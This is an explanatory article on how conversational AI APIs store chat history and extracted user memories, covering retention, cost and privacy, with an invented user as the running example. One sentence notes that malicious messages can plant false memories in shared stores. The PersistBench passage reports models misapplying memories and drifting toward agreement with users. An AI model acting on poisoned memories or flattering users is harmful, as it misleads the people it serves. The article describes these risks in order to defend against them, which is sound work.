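# Conversational APIs That Remember Users: How Stored History Personalises Responses, and the Privacy and Safety Trade-offs

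## What it means for a conversational API to remember a user

A conversational API (application programming interface) is a service through which software sends text to a large language model and gets a written reply. Companies use these services to put assistants into their own apps. Many of these assistants seem to remember people. For example, if someone mentions a diet on Monday, the restaurant suggestions on Friday take it into account. Software around the model stores what the person wrote, or a short note about it, and adds that text to the model's input on Friday, because the model itself retains nothing between the two days.

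A conversational API involves three parties. The provider is the company that runs the model, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. The developer builds an app on the provider's API. The user talks to the app, and may not know which provider's model it uses. The provider, the developer, or both can store the record of what the user said.

Mira, an invented user, plans trips with a travel app's assistant. In her first session (one continuous conversation), she asks for sugar-free meals because she has diabetes. In her second, she asks for a hotel near the Northgate Clinic for the night of 14 May. In her third, she asks for help with a message to her manager about taking 14 and 15 May off.

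### What a request contains

According to Anthropic's *Using the Messages API*, a request to Claude, Anthropic's family of models, specifies a model, a maximum reply length and a list of messages, each labelled as the user's or the assistant's. The developer can add system text with standing instructions, such as how to format answers. The API returns the reply with a count of the tokens read and written. Tokens are the pieces of text, often parts of words, that models read and write and that providers bill for. For Claude, a token averages about 3.5 English characters, according to Anthropic's *Glossary*.

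A stateless API, such as Anthropic's, keeps nothing between requests, so the caller must resend whatever the model should know. In one of Anthropic's examples, the greeting "Hello, Claude" makes a request of 12 tokens. The next request, a question about language models, is 30 tokens because it also contains the greeting and the assistant's answer. OpenAI's guide to conversation state likewise calls each text generation request "independent and stateless".

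Anthropic lets developers write the messages labelled as the assistant's by hand, so a developer can supply a conversation that never took place and the model will continue from it. The model receives genuine and invented records in the same form, as input. *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Chat* (Loomba and Leong, 2026), an explainer for the law firm ZwillGen, describes the model's apparent memory as "the model being handed its notes again and again".

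The notes have to fit in the model's context window, the maximum number of tokens it can handle in one request, counting the input, the reply and any reasoning the model writes before it replies. Anthropic's *Context windows* puts the largest at one million tokens, or roughly 3.5 million characters. That is ample for most chats, but resending the history uses more tokens with each request. If every exchange adds 200 tokens, the fiftieth request carries some 10,000, and the fifty requests together carry about 255,000. Milam and Lee (2025), in *Announcing Vertex AI Agent Engine Memory Bank available for everyone in preview*, say that pasting whole sessions into the input is slow and expensive, and that a model's output gets worse as irrelevant or misleading detail accumulates. They were launching Google's alternative and had a product to sell, but the rising cost follows from the token counts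 above.

### Four arrangements that go by the name of memory

**Re-sent history** is the oldest arrangement. The developer's app stores the conversation's messages, tool calls and replies as they occurred, and sends them with each API request. (A tool call is the model's request to run other software, such as a hotel search.) The developer decides what to keep.

With a **stored conversation**, the provider keeps the record. The app sends the new message and an identifier, and the provider's server adds the earlier turns to the input. This kind of API is called stateful. With OpenAI's API, a request can refer to the previous response, or the app can create a conversation object with a lasting identifier and return to it from other sessions and devices. The model still has to process the old text, and OpenAI bills all the earlier tokens in a chain of responses as input, even though the developer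 sent them only once.

**Extracted memories** are short statements about a user that software, usually a language model, has picked out of the conversation history. Milam and Lee give the example "I prefer aisle seats on flights". Each statement goes into a memory store under a scope, a label such as a user identifier that decides whose memories may be read and merged together. Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *PersistBench*, a set of tests for the misuse of memories, write the simplest version as

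p = [M<sub>u</sub> ∥ q]

where M<sub>u</sub> is the set of statements held about user u, q is the user's new query, and p is the prompt that the model receives, with one piece of text joined to the other. Because a model usually writes the statements, they can misreport what the user said. Loomba and Leong imagine a person with a gluten allergy who asks for a bakery on behalf of a friend who loves sponge cake. The system concludes that the allergy has gone, stores that, and applies it to later recommendations.

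A **standing user profile** is one record, with fields such as name, home airport and diet, that the app includes in full in every request, whatever the topic. With extracted memories, the app can choose which to include. However, Pulipaka and colleagues cite system prompts that outsiders extracted from consumer assistants, which suggest that these assistants usually add a fixed set of memories at the start of each conversation. Extracted memories used this way amount to a profile.

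An app can use several of these methods at once. Mira's app might resend the current session, keep memories extracted from earlier ones, and store her home airport in a profile.

### Why training and caching are different

All four arrangements leave the model unchanged, whereas training adjusts its parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its output. Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on additional data, so a company that fine-tuned a model on its users' chats would be changing the model itself. OpenAI does not train on data sent through its API without the customer's explicit consent, and OpenAI's *New tools for building agents* (2025) applies the same default to business data that the company stores. A provider may therefore store users' data even if it does not train on it. Loomba and Leong note that saved information typically sits in a database that someone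 can search, correct and delete from, which is not true of what a model absorbed in training.

Prompt caching lets a provider reuse earlier computation when a new request opens with exactly the same text. When a model processes text, it computes intermediate numbers that let it refer back to earlier tokens. According to OpenAI's caching guide, the cache holds these numbers and "not the tokens themselves", with a default minimum lifetime of 30 minutes on its newer models. At the usual rates, processing the same opening in ten requests costs 2.15 times the price of processing it once, instead of ten times. Caching differs from memory, even though the provider keeps data between requests, because the old text must still be part of each request and the cache cannot supply a fact that the request lacks. Caching also affects where a developer puts memories. A change near the start of the prompt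 prevents reuse of everything after it, so OpenAI advises placing user-specific content towards the end.

### Mira's third session

A user named Mira types, "Help me write to my manager. I need 14 and 15 May off." Apart from the app's own instructions, the model's input depends on how the API's memory is set up.

| Arrangement | Text in the model's input |
|---|---|
| No state | Her request, and nothing else |
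| Full history | Every message and reply from the two earlier sessions, including her diabetes, the sugar-free meals and the hotels near the Northgate Clinic, followed by her request |
| Extracted memories | "User has diabetes and wants sugar-free meals." "User needs a hotel near Northgate Clinic on 14 May." Then her request |

With no state, the model can only draft a plain request for leave, which is probably what Mira wants. With either of the other inputs, it could write that she needs the days for a clinic appointment about her diabetes. But Mira never gave that reason. She may be visiting a relative, and even if the guess is right, she may not want her employer to know.

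The extracted version uses far fewer tokens than the full history, under 30 for the two statements by Anthropic's rule of thumb. It also omits the circumstances in which she spoke and places the diabetes directly beside the clinic. If she had asked for restaurants near the hotel, the same two lines would have saved her from explaining her diet again.

### From resent messages to managed memory

At first, developers had their apps manage the conversation history and resend all of it with each request. OpenAI's Chat Completions API works this way. When OpenAI released a newer API in March 2025, Willison (2025) noted in *OpenAI API* that the company had offered Chat Completions for a couple of years and that others in the industry had widely copied it.

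OpenAI had already tried storing conversation history for developers with the Assistants API, released in beta on 6 November 2023. OpenAI's *New models and developer products announced at DevDay* (2023) presented persistent threads as the key change. Developers added each new message to a thread, and OpenAI kept the history. The Responses API followed on 11 March 2025, along with a plan to retire Assistants. Later that year, OpenAI told customers in an email, which one of them posted as *Deprecation Notice*, that the launch of Conversations had brought Responses level with Assistants. The Assistants API closed on 26 August 2026. OpenAI's *Assistants migration guide* explains that threads could store only messages, whereas conversations also store tool calls and their results. The call that fetched messages from a thread no longer works, even for developers who left their only copy with OpenAI,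 so the guide tells developers to rebuild old chats from their own stored copies.

Google made the same move in December 2025 with a public beta of its Interactions API. Google had designed its earlier interface, generateContent, mainly for stateless exchanges, according to its *Interactions API* announcement, and the new one added optional storage on the server. Techzine described Google as following OpenAI's path. The API became generally available in June 2026, and Çevik and Schmid, in *Interactions API*, called it Google's primary API for its models and agents (systems that use tools to carry out a task in several steps). API Evangelist (2026), a blog on API design, saw the release as a tacit admission that resending the whole conversation would never suit agents that run for minutes at a time. Anthropic's main API remains stateless by default, with a beta option that stores a conversation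 only briefly.

Over the same period, developers became able to rent services that manage extracted memories, which in 2023 they would have had to build themselves. Google previewed Memory Bank on 8 July 2025. Amazon's AgentCore, a platform for agents that includes a memory service, became generally available on 13 October 2025, according to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2025). By March 2026, it could notify developers whenever a memory record was created or changed. In *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Memory announces streaming notifications for long-term memory* (2026), AWS recommends using these notifications for auditing. Anthropic released a public beta of memory for its hosted agents on 23 April 2026. It stores memories as files that developers can export and edit, and logs which session each memory came from, according to Anthropic's *Built-in memory for Claude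 Managed Agents*.

### Evidence from consumer assistants, and the trade-off

Most studies of real people's stored memories use consumer assistants, mainly ChatGPT, rather than apps built on an API, but the process is similar enough for the findings to be useful. According to Pulipaka and colleagues, ChatGPT extracts memories at each turn of a conversation, Claude extracts them at the end of a session, and both then add the text to the prompt. Google Cloud's *Agent Platform Memory Bank* similarly lets developers generate memories after every turn or every session, retrieve all of them or only the most relevant, and insert them into the prompt.

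One company is both provider and developer of ChatGPT, whereas in Mira's travel app a separate developer chooses what to extract and when to use it. Findings about how a model handles a memory in its input therefore apply to APIs better than findings about what a particular product stores.

PersistBench, an early test of how memory can go wrong, gave 18 models invented sets of memories and a query. When a memory from one part of the user's life didn't belong in an answer about another, the median model failed 53% of the time. When a stored belief or trait could pull the answer towards agreement with the user, the median failure rate was 97%. The cases came from a search for combinations likely to make models fail, and only those that did were kept, so these rates don't estimate everyday error. PersistBench also tested whether models used memories when they should, and this ability correlated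 only weakly with avoiding misuse. GPT-5.2 had the lowest failure rates on the two kinds of misuse, while Claude Opus 4.5 did best where a memory was needed. Both models have since been superseded.

A developer cannot avoid the problem by storing only harmless facts, because useful facts are often sensitive. The restaurant list is useful to Mira because it takes her diabetes into account. But once her diagnosis is stored, it can also appear in a message to her manager, support a wrong guess about why she is going to a clinic, or help an assistant influence what she believes and buys.

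## Choosing where the conversation history is kept

The developer of Mira's travel app can keep the conversation history in the app's own database or leave it on the provider's servers. OpenAI and Google support both options. The choice determines who has to delete the record and how long it lasts if nobody deletes it, but makes little difference to the bill.

OpenAI's Responses API and Google's Interactions API save each request and its reply for later use unless the developer sets the `store` parameter to false.

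### Resending everything with storage off

With `store=false`, the app sends the whole conversation every time, including standing instructions and the results of any tool calls. OpenAI doesn't save a response object for the app to return to, but it keeps abuse monitoring logs for up to 30 days. These contain copies of requests and replies that help it detect misuse. According to OpenAI's data guide, it may also hold the encrypted numbers in its prompt cache for up to 24 hours. The developer has to store the conversation to resend it, so Mira's diabetes is recorded in the travel company's database, under whatever security and deletion schedule the company has set up.

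Besides messages and replies, the conversation history can include a model's reasoning. Reasoning models work through a problem in text before they reply, and that text can be useful on later turns. OpenAI does not show it to developers, but when storage is off, the API returns it in encrypted form, as reasoning items that the app keeps and sends back with the next request. OpenAI's reasoning guide tells developers to return every output item in its original order and add new messages at the end. If the model has stopped to call a tool, the returned items let it continue its reasoning when the results arrive. Models in the GPT-5.6 family also use reasoning from earlier turns by default, while older ones use only the current turn's.

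An app can lose this reasoning without its developer noticing. OpenAI removes the reasoning items when the app switches to another model family, moves to a less capable model or changes organisation, partly to guard against distillation (training one model on another's output). From GPT-6.2 onwards, it also removes an item if the developer has edited or inserted anything before it.

If the travel company blanks out the word "diabetes" in Mira's first message, the model loses all the reasoning that came after that message. Deleting the whole message does not by itself remove that reasoning, but a later reasoning item may still refer to her diabetes, and the developer cannot decrypt it to check. Deleting the later reasoning items as well is safer. The response's `input_transformations` field helps developers find out why the API removed an item.

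In February 2026, apps that spread their requests over several accounts broke because reasoning items are tied to the organisation that created them. *Incident Report* (Kankute, Dholakia and Jaff, 2026) describes how this affected users of LiteLLM, software that routes requests to model providers. When a follow-up request used a different organisation's key, OpenAI's API could not verify the reasoning items' encrypted content, and the request failed. An app that balances its load this way needs to keep each conversation on the account that started it, or leave out the reasoning items.

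Software that assembles the history for the developer can omit part of it. Agno, a framework for building agents, has a connector to Google's API. When storage is off, the connector sends the user's messages, the tool calls and the tool results but leaves out the assistant's ordinary replies, according to Agno's *Gemini Interactions*. If the assistant had suggested three neighbourhoods and Mira answered "the second one", the model would receive her answer without the suggestions. Developers can catch this kind of error by logging and reading a real request from late in a test conversation.

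### Chaining responses by identifier

When the app sends the last response's ID as `previous_response_id`, OpenAI adds the earlier messages, replies, tool calls and available reasoning to the model's input.

Standing instructions are an exception, because text in the `instructions` field applies only to a single request. OpenAI's API reference presents this as a convenience for developers who want to swap instructions between turns. But if an app sends "never guess at a user's medical condition" only with the first request, the rule no longer applies by the second. The developer can resend the text each time. Alternatively, OpenAI's caching guide suggests putting reusable instructions in a developer message at the start of the input, where they stay in the history.

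A chain works only while OpenAI still has the earlier responses, which it stores for 30 days by default. If Mira comes back after six weeks, the app should be ready to start a new chain from its own copy of the messages. If the developer kept no copy, the app may have to ask her to start again.

### A durable conversation object

With the Conversations API, the app creates a conversation object once and refers to it in every request. According to OpenAI's description, quoted in the forum post *New: Responses API feature*, the API places the object's existing items before the new input, then adds both the input and the output to the object when the response is complete. The app therefore needs to store only one identifier for the whole conversation, whereas a chain produces a new one at every turn. A request cannot use both a conversation object and a chain, according to OpenAI's API reference.

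Items in a conversation object stay until someone deletes them, including the items from any response attached to the conversation. The 30-day period does not apply to them. OpenAI's data guide also lists abuse monitoring retention for conversations as "until deleted", compared with 30 days for most other endpoints (the addresses to which an app sends each kind of request). If the travel app put all three of Mira's sessions in one conversation object, the mentions of her diabetes and the clinic, and the note to her manager, could still be stored years later.

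OpenAI's *Delete a conversation* warns that deleting a conversation does not delete the items in it. If a developer makes only that call and tells Mira that her chat is gone, her messages may still be stored. The app has to delete the items separately, preferably before it deletes the conversation.

### Google's chain of interactions

Google's Interactions API saves each turn as an interaction, which contains the user's input, the model's thoughts, any tool calls and results, and the final output. To continue the conversation, the app sends the interaction's identifier as `previous_interaction_id` with the new message, and the earlier inputs and outputs carry over. The app has to resend the system instructions, the list of available tools, and settings such as the level of thinking with every request.

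Developers can switch models partway through a chain. Google suggests collecting information with its Deep Research agent and summarising it with an ordinary model. The next model must accept every kind of output already in the conversation, so a text-only model cannot continue a conversation that contains a generated image. Interactions expire after a period that developers can set to at most 55 days, so Google's chain is closer to OpenAI's chained responses than to a conversation object.

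### What twenty turns cost

Suppose Mira sends 20 messages of 100 tokens each and receives replies of 300 tokens. Each request contains her new message and all the earlier exchanges, at 400 tokens per exchange. Over n turns, the model reads

100n + 400 × n(n − 1)/2

input tokens. For 20 turns that is 2,000 + 76,000 = 78,000, of which only 2,000 are new text from Mira. For 40 turns it is 316,000, about four times as many for twice the conversation. Instructions, tool results and reasoning would add to these figures.

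Chaining by identifier reduces what the app sends from 78,000 tokens to 2,000, but the bill stays the same because OpenAI still charges for the earlier tokens. Agno's documentation warns that Google's API also charges for earlier context, even when the app sends only new messages. The saving in data is small for plain text, since the full 78,000 tokens come to less than 300 kilobytes at about 3.5 characters a token.

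Caching does lower the bill, whether the app resends the history or chains it. On GPT-5.6 and later models, OpenAI charges 1.25 times the ordinary input price to write text to the cache and, on most of them, a tenth of the ordinary price to read it back. The cache stores the opening of a request only if it is at least 1,024 tokens long. Mira's first three requests, of 100, 500 and 900 tokens, are too short, so they are charged at the full rate. The fourth has 1,300 tokens, and writing them costs as much as 1,625 ordinary tokens. After that, each request reads the existing history from the cache and writes 400 new tokens, made up of the last reply and her next message. Over the remaining 16 turns, the reads cost as much as 6,880 ordinary tokens and the writes as much as 8,000. The total for the conversation is equivalent to 18,005 ordinary tokens.

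| Arrangement | Tokens the app sends | Tokens the model reads | Cost, in ordinary input tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resending, no caching | 78,000 | 78,000 | 78,000 |
| Chaining by identifier, no caching | 2,000 | 78,000 | 78,000 |
| Resending with caching | 78,000 | 78,000 | About 18,000 |
| Chaining with caching | 2,000 | 78,000 | About 18,000 |
| Resending only the last five exchanges, no caching | 36,000 | 36,000 | 36,000 |

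The calculation assumes that Mira never pauses for more than 30 minutes, the default minimum lifetime of a cache entry. If she stops for lunch before her last message and the entry expires, sending that message costs the equivalent of 9,625 tokens instead of 1,230. Developers can pay for a 12-hour lifetime at 2.5 times the ordinary write price, which would raise the total for the 20 turns to about 27,600.

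Dropping old messages is a common way to save tokens, but it can cost more than keeping them, as the last row of the table shows. The start of the prompt changes at every turn, so it no longer matches what is in the cache. The model reads fewer than half as many tokens, yet the app pays twice as much as it would for the full history with caching. The shorter history becomes cheaper per request only from about the 42nd turn. A developer may still prefer it for privacy, since it stops the app from sending an early remark about diabetes with every later question.

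It is unclear how much chaining improves caching in practice. OpenAI's *Migrate to the Responses API* reports that cache use was 40% to 80% better with Responses than with Chat Completions in internal tests, but OpenAI does not separate the effect of storing the conversation from other differences between the APIs. An app that resends exactly the same text should get much of the caching benefit without chaining.

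OpenAI also doesn't promise that every request will find a cached copy. In July 2026, a developer reported in *Gpt-5.6 prompt caching fails on partial prefixes* that requests with a long shared opening and a different final message never reused the cache and were charged for writing the whole prompt each time. If that happened throughout Mira's conversation, caching would raise the cost to about 97,000 tokens, more than without caching. The `cached_tokens` count in each response shows whether caching is working.

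### How long providers keep the record

The retention periods below come from OpenAI's and Google's documentation as of November 2026. Under a zero data retention arrangement, a provider does not keep customer content after answering, with listed exceptions.

| Stored record | Default period | How to keep less | Zero data retention |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI response object | 30 days in one guide, "at least 30 days" in another | Set `store=false` | Eligible, and OpenAI then treats `store` as false |
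| OpenAI conversation object and its items | Until deleted | Delete the items and the object | Not eligible |
| Google interaction | 55 days on the paid tier, 1 day on the free tier | Set `store=false`, delete it, or on the paid tier choose 7, 14 or 28 days | Possible on Google Cloud, with `store=false` |
| Deep Research session on Google Cloud | 7 days | Delete it early | The developer cannot turn storage off |

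Google's default periods have not changed since the launch in December 2025, when Techzine's *Google Interactions API makes AI agents faster and more efficient* gave the same figures, but developers now have more control over them. In June 2026, Google's documentation offered no shorter period for paid projects, and a developer could delete an interaction only by supplying its identifier. Tech Dev Notes' *Gemini API documentation updates* (2026), a log of changes to Google's developer pages, dates the choice of 7, 14, 28 or 55 days to 9 July. Developers can now also find and delete stored interactions in AI Studio, Google's web console. Google says the setting marks logs for deletion after the chosen period. A short period can prevent a user from resuming a conversation.

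The two wordings for OpenAI's response objects differ in meaning. "At least 30 days" sets a minimum, so OpenAI may keep a response longer. In the forum thread *Data retention for model response*, one developer complained that OpenAI had removed none of the responses stored since the API's launch. This is a single user's report, and OpenAI may have changed its practice since. A travel company that wants to promise Mira deletion within 30 days should delete the responses itself or not store them.

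Customers need OpenAI's approval to use zero data retention, which they can then apply to their whole organisation or to individual projects. Responses and Chat Completions are eligible, except for some features, and so are the endpoints for embeddings (lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text), speech transcription and real-time conversation. Conversations, uploaded files, vector stores (searchable collections of documents), batch jobs, fine-tuning and the Agents API are not eligible, and OpenAI may keep storing data from them even when a customer has zero data retention switched on. A travel company could therefore win approval, tell users that OpenAI keeps nothing, and still have Mira's messages stored in a conversation object with no expiry date.

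To get zero data retention on Google Cloud, developers have to configure several settings. According to *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform and zero data retention*, they need to set `store=false` explicitly, because omitting the parameter turns storage on for every model. They also need to deal with Google's abuse monitoring logs. Caching, which is limited to 24 hours, is on by default, but developers can turn it off. OpenAI's main models are available through Google Cloud, but a customer's existing approval from OpenAI does not apply there. Even with `store=false`, Google can log prompts to those models and their replies for up to 30 days.

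### Mistakes that leave data behind or break the chat

Default storage can lead developers to keep users' conversations unintentionally, whether they released code first written as a quick test or deliberately chose a stateless interface. In projects created on or after 26 October 2026, Google logs calls to its older interface, generateContent, by default if billing is enabled. According to Google's *Data logging and sharing*, these logs are kept for up to 55 days by default, and project owners can switch logging off. Logs that a developer copies into a dataset, perhaps to test the assistant on real questions, have no set retention period, so a copy of one of Mira's requests could remain after the original log is deleted.

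Losing identifiers is harder to fix. Suppose the travel app saves Mira's response identifiers only on her phone. If she replaces the phone and then asks the company to delete her chats, its server has no record of which stored responses are hers. Developers in *Data retention for model response* said that OpenAI's API offered no way to list stored responses, so the company would have to search the logs page of OpenAI's dashboard by hand. Google's console now gives paid projects a similar fallback. It is far easier to save each identifier and its date with the user's account when the response arrives.

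Setting `store=false` in the middle of a chained conversation also causes problems, because the next request has no stored turn to refer to. On Google's API, an app cannot continue from an interaction it chose not to store. With OpenAI's conversation objects, the failure may be silent. The developer who posted *"Conversations" issue with "store": false* found that the model still answered, but OpenAI never added the new turns to the conversation. To a user like Mira, the assistant would seem to forget whatever she had just said. The sample response in the complaint dates from September 2025, and OpenAI may have fixed the problem since, so developers should test the current behaviour before relying on it.

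Background requests let the model work for several minutes while the app checks back for the result, so they need some storage. Google does not allow them with `store=false`. OpenAI does, and keeps the result for roughly ten minutes so that the app can collect it. In June 2026, OpenAI's *Background mode* warned that using the feature broke zero data retention guarantees. OpenAI now runs background requests from zero-retention projects with `store=false`, keeping the same temporary copy. Even with storage explicitly on, background results may disappear earlier than a developer intends. In August 2026, the forum post *Background: true responses return 404* reported that they were unavailable after about 20 minutes, while ordinary responses in the same tests remained. It is therefore safer for an app to save a background result as soon as it is ready.

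None of these settings governs data that the assistant passes to other companies. If the travel app connects the model to a booking firm's server, the model may send that server a search for hotels near the Northgate Clinic on 14 May. According to OpenAI's data guide, the third party's own retention policy applies to that copy, even when the customer has zero data retention. A provider's own tools can also have separate rules, including the map and search tools that a travel assistant may use most. On Google Cloud, when an app bases its answers on Google Maps data (known as grounding), Google stores the prompts, context and output for 30 days, and the developer cannot disable this. Grounding with Google Search involves storage for up to three days.

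### Which option suits which app

A developer can settle most cases with four questions, taken in this order.

1. **Will a later request need this text?** If not, send it once with `store=false`.
2. **Is the provider allowed to keep it?** If a contract, a law or a promise to users rules this out, resend the history from the app's own database with `store=false`, including the encrypted reasoning items. Apply for zero data retention if the abuse monitoring logs are also a problem.
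3. **Will the conversation end well within the provider's retention period?** If so, chaining by identifier is the simplest choice, provided the app saves every identifier.
4. **Does it have to last longer?** Keep a copy in the app's own database. Use a conversation object only if indefinite storage is acceptable and the app can delete the items as well as the object.

A one-off query, such as a request to translate a menu, does not need to be stored. Storing it would give the provider a copy that no later answer uses.

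A support chat about a cancelled booking usually reaches the third question. The chat may close after a few days, so OpenAI's 30 days or a 14-day setting at Google would cover it. But many companies keep their own transcripts of support chats for staff and for complaints. These companies already have everything except the reasoning items, so they gain little from a second copy at the provider. Resending the history is then the better choice, and it leaves them free to change providers. The second question may also lead to resending if customers might mention their health, as Mira did when she asked for sugar-free meals.

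A conversation object is a poor fit for a long-term companion, an assistant that someone talks to every day for months or years, because the history keeps growing. At 20 exchanges a day of 400 tokens each, it grows by 8,000 tokens a day and would fill even a million-token context window in about four months. Long before then, the model would have to read hundreds of thousands of old tokens, including private details, to answer each "good morning". The developer does better to keep the full history in the app's own database with a stated time to live (the period after which the app deletes an item automatically), send only recent messages, and use extracted memories for what the assistant should know from earlier.

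## Turning conversations into stored memories and recalling them

An app that uses extracted memories has to create them during or after a conversation and find the relevant ones when the user returns. Memory services handle both steps.

### From a session to a memory in Google's Memory Bank

Google's Memory Bank is a useful example because developers can inspect the result of each stage. The travel app opens a session under Mira's user ID and records her messages, the assistant's replies and any tool actions as events. At the end of the session, or more frequently, the app calls Memory Bank to generate memories from those events. According to Google Cloud, developers can also let the assistant choose what to save and when, and write those memories directly.

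Generation starts with extraction. A model reads the conversation and keeps only information that matches one of the developer's memory topics. Google Cloud's *Generate memories* lists four topics that apply by default:

- personal information, such as names, relationships, hobbies and important dates
- user preferences, whether the user stated them or only implied them
- key conversation events and task outcomes, such as a flight booking with its dates
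- explicit instructions to remember or forget something

Under Memory Bank's default topics, Mira's diabetes counts as personal information, her sugar-free meals as a preference, and her search for a hotel near the Northgate Clinic as a key event. Memory Bank could therefore store all three, though she might want to keep them out of a message to her manager. Developers can remove topics or write their own, using sample conversations to show what to extract.

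Extraction covers text and files, including images, but ignores tool calls and their results. Memory Bank won't record a booking reference returned by the hotel system unless the assistant also mentions it to Mira. In Google's image example, a user sends a photo of a golden retriever with the words "This is my dog", and Memory Bank records the breed. A photo of a medicine packet could similarly become a written statement about the user's health.

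The next step is consolidation, which compares the extracted facts with the memories already held. Memory Bank reports what it did to each memory:

| Action | Meaning | What Mira might say to cause it |
|---|---|---|
| CREATED | No existing memory covered the new fact | "I prefer aisle seats." |
| UPDATED | An existing memory covered similar ground, and its text may have changed | "I've given up gluten as well as sugar." |
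| DELETED | The new fact contradicted an existing memory | "I eat sugar again now." |

Developers can turn consolidation off. They can also extract facts themselves, perhaps so that staff can review each one, and submit up to five at a time for Memory Bank to merge.

By default, a memory's scope is the user ID from the session. If the developer adds the session ID to the scope, the memories from Mira's three sessions are kept separate. That might suit a helpdesk that handles each case on its own, but the travel assistant would no longer recall her diet for her next trip.

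Generating memories takes time, so Google recommends doing it in the background in live apps. If Mira starts a second chat straight after the first, the memories from the first may not be ready.

When she sends a message, the app can fetch every memory in her scope, which works well if there are only a handful, or it can fetch only those most similar to the current conversation. It then inserts them into the prompt. The developer can also give memories a time to live, so that the memory of the hotel search is deleted after the trip.

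### How similarity search chooses memories

Similarity search compares embeddings, the lists of numbers (or vectors) that represent texts. Texts with related meanings get vectors that point in similar directions, so the search returns the memories whose vectors lie closest to that of the user's new message. A common measure of closeness is cosine similarity:

cos(q, m) = (q · m) / (‖q‖ × ‖m‖)

Here q is the vector for the message and m is the vector for a memory. Multiplying the numbers in matching positions and adding the products gives q · m. ‖q‖ is the length of q, the square root of the sum of its squared numbers. A similarity of 1 means the vectors point the same way, and 0 means they are at right angles.

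Suppose each vector had three numbers, the first for food, the second for health, and the third for travel and dates. (Real embeddings have hundreds of numbers, without such clear meanings.) A request from Mira for a restaurant near her hotel might have the vector (4, 0, 3), and one for help with the message about taking 14 and 15 May off might have (0, 0, 2).

| Memory | Vector | Similarity to the restaurant request | Similarity to the message for her manager |
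|---|---|---|---|
| "User has diabetes and wants sugar-free meals." | (4, 3, 0) | 16 / (5 × 5) = 0.64 | 0 / (2 × 5) = 0 |
| "User needs a hotel near Northgate Clinic on 14 May." | (0, 3, 4) | 12 / (5 × 5) = 0.48 | 8 / (2 × 5) = 0.80 |

If the app retrieves one memory per request, it retrieves her diet for the restaurant search, which is what she needs. For the message to her manager, it retrieves the clinic, because the message and the clinic memory both concern 14 May. Requiring a similarity of at least 0.7 would make the results worse, because the app would no longer retrieve the diet for the restaurant search but would still retrieve the clinic for the message. Similarity search finds memories on a related subject, but it doesn't measure whether the user would want them mentioned.

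Vectors can also miss exact names, so some systems add keyword matching. *Beyond Memory Construction* (Cai, Deng and colleagues, 2026) describes Threader, a research system that combines cosine similarity, keyword matching and a model that re-ranks the candidates. In the paper's tests, leaving out the vectors cut accuracy from 90.6% to 84.6%, while leaving out either the keyword matching or the re-ranking cut it to 88.2%.

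### Anthropic's memory stores

With Anthropic's hosted agents, the model extracts and retrieves memories itself. According to Anthropic's *Using agent memory*, a memory store appears as a folder in the agent's working environment, and each memory is a text file. Claude learns the folder's location from a note in the system prompt, then reads, writes and edits the files with the same tools it uses for any others.

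Claude might keep Mira's diet and diabetes in one file and her May trip in another. In her next session, it could take her diabetes into account only if it opened the first file. Developers can make that more likely by giving each store up to 4,096 characters of instructions, such as an instruction to check the store before starting any task.

A store can hold 2,000 memories, each up to 100 kB, or about 25,000 tokens. A full store of maximum-size memories would contain 50 million tokens, fifty times Claude's largest context window, so Claude has to choose which ones to open. Anthropic recommends many small memories on specific subjects. Once a store reaches 2,000 memories, attempts to add another fail and the assistant may seem to stop learning about its user, although Claude can still edit existing memories.

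A store belongs to the developer's workspace, not to any one user. The developer has to create a store for Mira and attach it when her session begins, because stores can't be added or removed later. A session can have up to eight stores, so the travel app could attach Mira's own store and a shared one with visa rules. Stores are read-write by default, which allows a malicious message to plant false memories. The shared store should be read-only so that nothing Mira says can end up in other users' sessions.

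Developers can tidy a memory store by running what Anthropic calls a dreaming session, which condenses scattered memories and writes the result to a new store. The original does not change, so developers can check the new version before switching to it.

### Microsoft, Amazon and ChatGPT

Microsoft's Foundry Agent Service has a memory feature in preview that, like Memory Bank, uses language models to extract and merge memories. The feature stores three types of memory, all on by default. A user profile holds lasting preferences and personal context, and Microsoft recommends retrieving it near the start of each conversation. Chat summaries cover earlier topics, and the app retrieves them turn by turn. Procedural memories record how the agent carried out a task, such as checking a hotel's cancellation terms before booking.

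Microsoft reports in *Making agent memory more reliable, transparent, and production-ready* (2026) that procedural memory improved results by about 5% on two benchmarks of agent tasks, including its own STATE-Bench.

A memory store in Foundry can have up to 100 scopes, with up to 10,000 memories in each. If every user has a separate scope, an app with 5,000 users needs 50 stores.

Amazon's AgentCore Memory records events by session and by actor (usually the user). According to AWS's *Use long-term memory*, it extracts long-term memories only after the developer adds a strategy, a rule that defines what to look for. Developers therefore have to choose what to extract, whereas Google and Microsoft provide defaults.

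AgentCore files each extracted memory under a path called a namespace. AWS's *Memory organization in AgentCore Memory* lists patterns that cover anything from a single session to the whole memory resource. A path with Mira's actor ID but no session ID would keep her diet available from one trip to the next. If the developer left out the actor ID too, her memories would share a namespace with everyone else's.

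ChatGPT is an example of how memory in consumer products has changed. In April 2024 it began saving memories during conversations, mostly when a user gave a strong cue such as "remember". OpenAI acknowledged in a statement quoted by the technology news site Thurrott that these memories often went stale and could contradict one another. It added a background process in April 2025 and replaced it with a more capable version in June 2026. According to OpenAI's *Dreaming*, the process draws on many past conversations and revises memories as time passes. After a trip, for example, "You're going to Singapore in July" becomes "You went to Singapore in July 2026". OpenAI also cut the computing needed to serve free users by a factor of about five, which made it practical to offer them the feature.

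ChatGPT users can read a summary of what it remembers, correct details, and say which topics it should raise and when. The summary shows only highlights, so it may omit something that still affects the answers. OpenAI suggests asking ChatGPT for more detail. A developer who stores memories as separate statements can show users all of them.

### Old versions that outlast a memory

Memory Bank and Anthropic's memory stores both keep a history of changes. Google Cloud's *Memory revisions* describes a copy saved for each change, containing the newly extracted fact and the merged text. Anthropic's *Memory Versions* describes a similar record that also identifies the session, user, service account or API key that made the change.

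| | Memory Bank revisions | Anthropic memory versions |
|---|---|---|
| How long they last | 365 days by default; the developer can change this | At least 30 days; recent versions stay longer |
| After the memory's deletion | Readable for up to 48 hours | Remain in the store |
| How to undo a change | Roll back to an earlier revision | Copy the old text into the memory again |
| How to keep less | Turn revisions off or set a shorter period | Blank individual versions, or delete the whole store |

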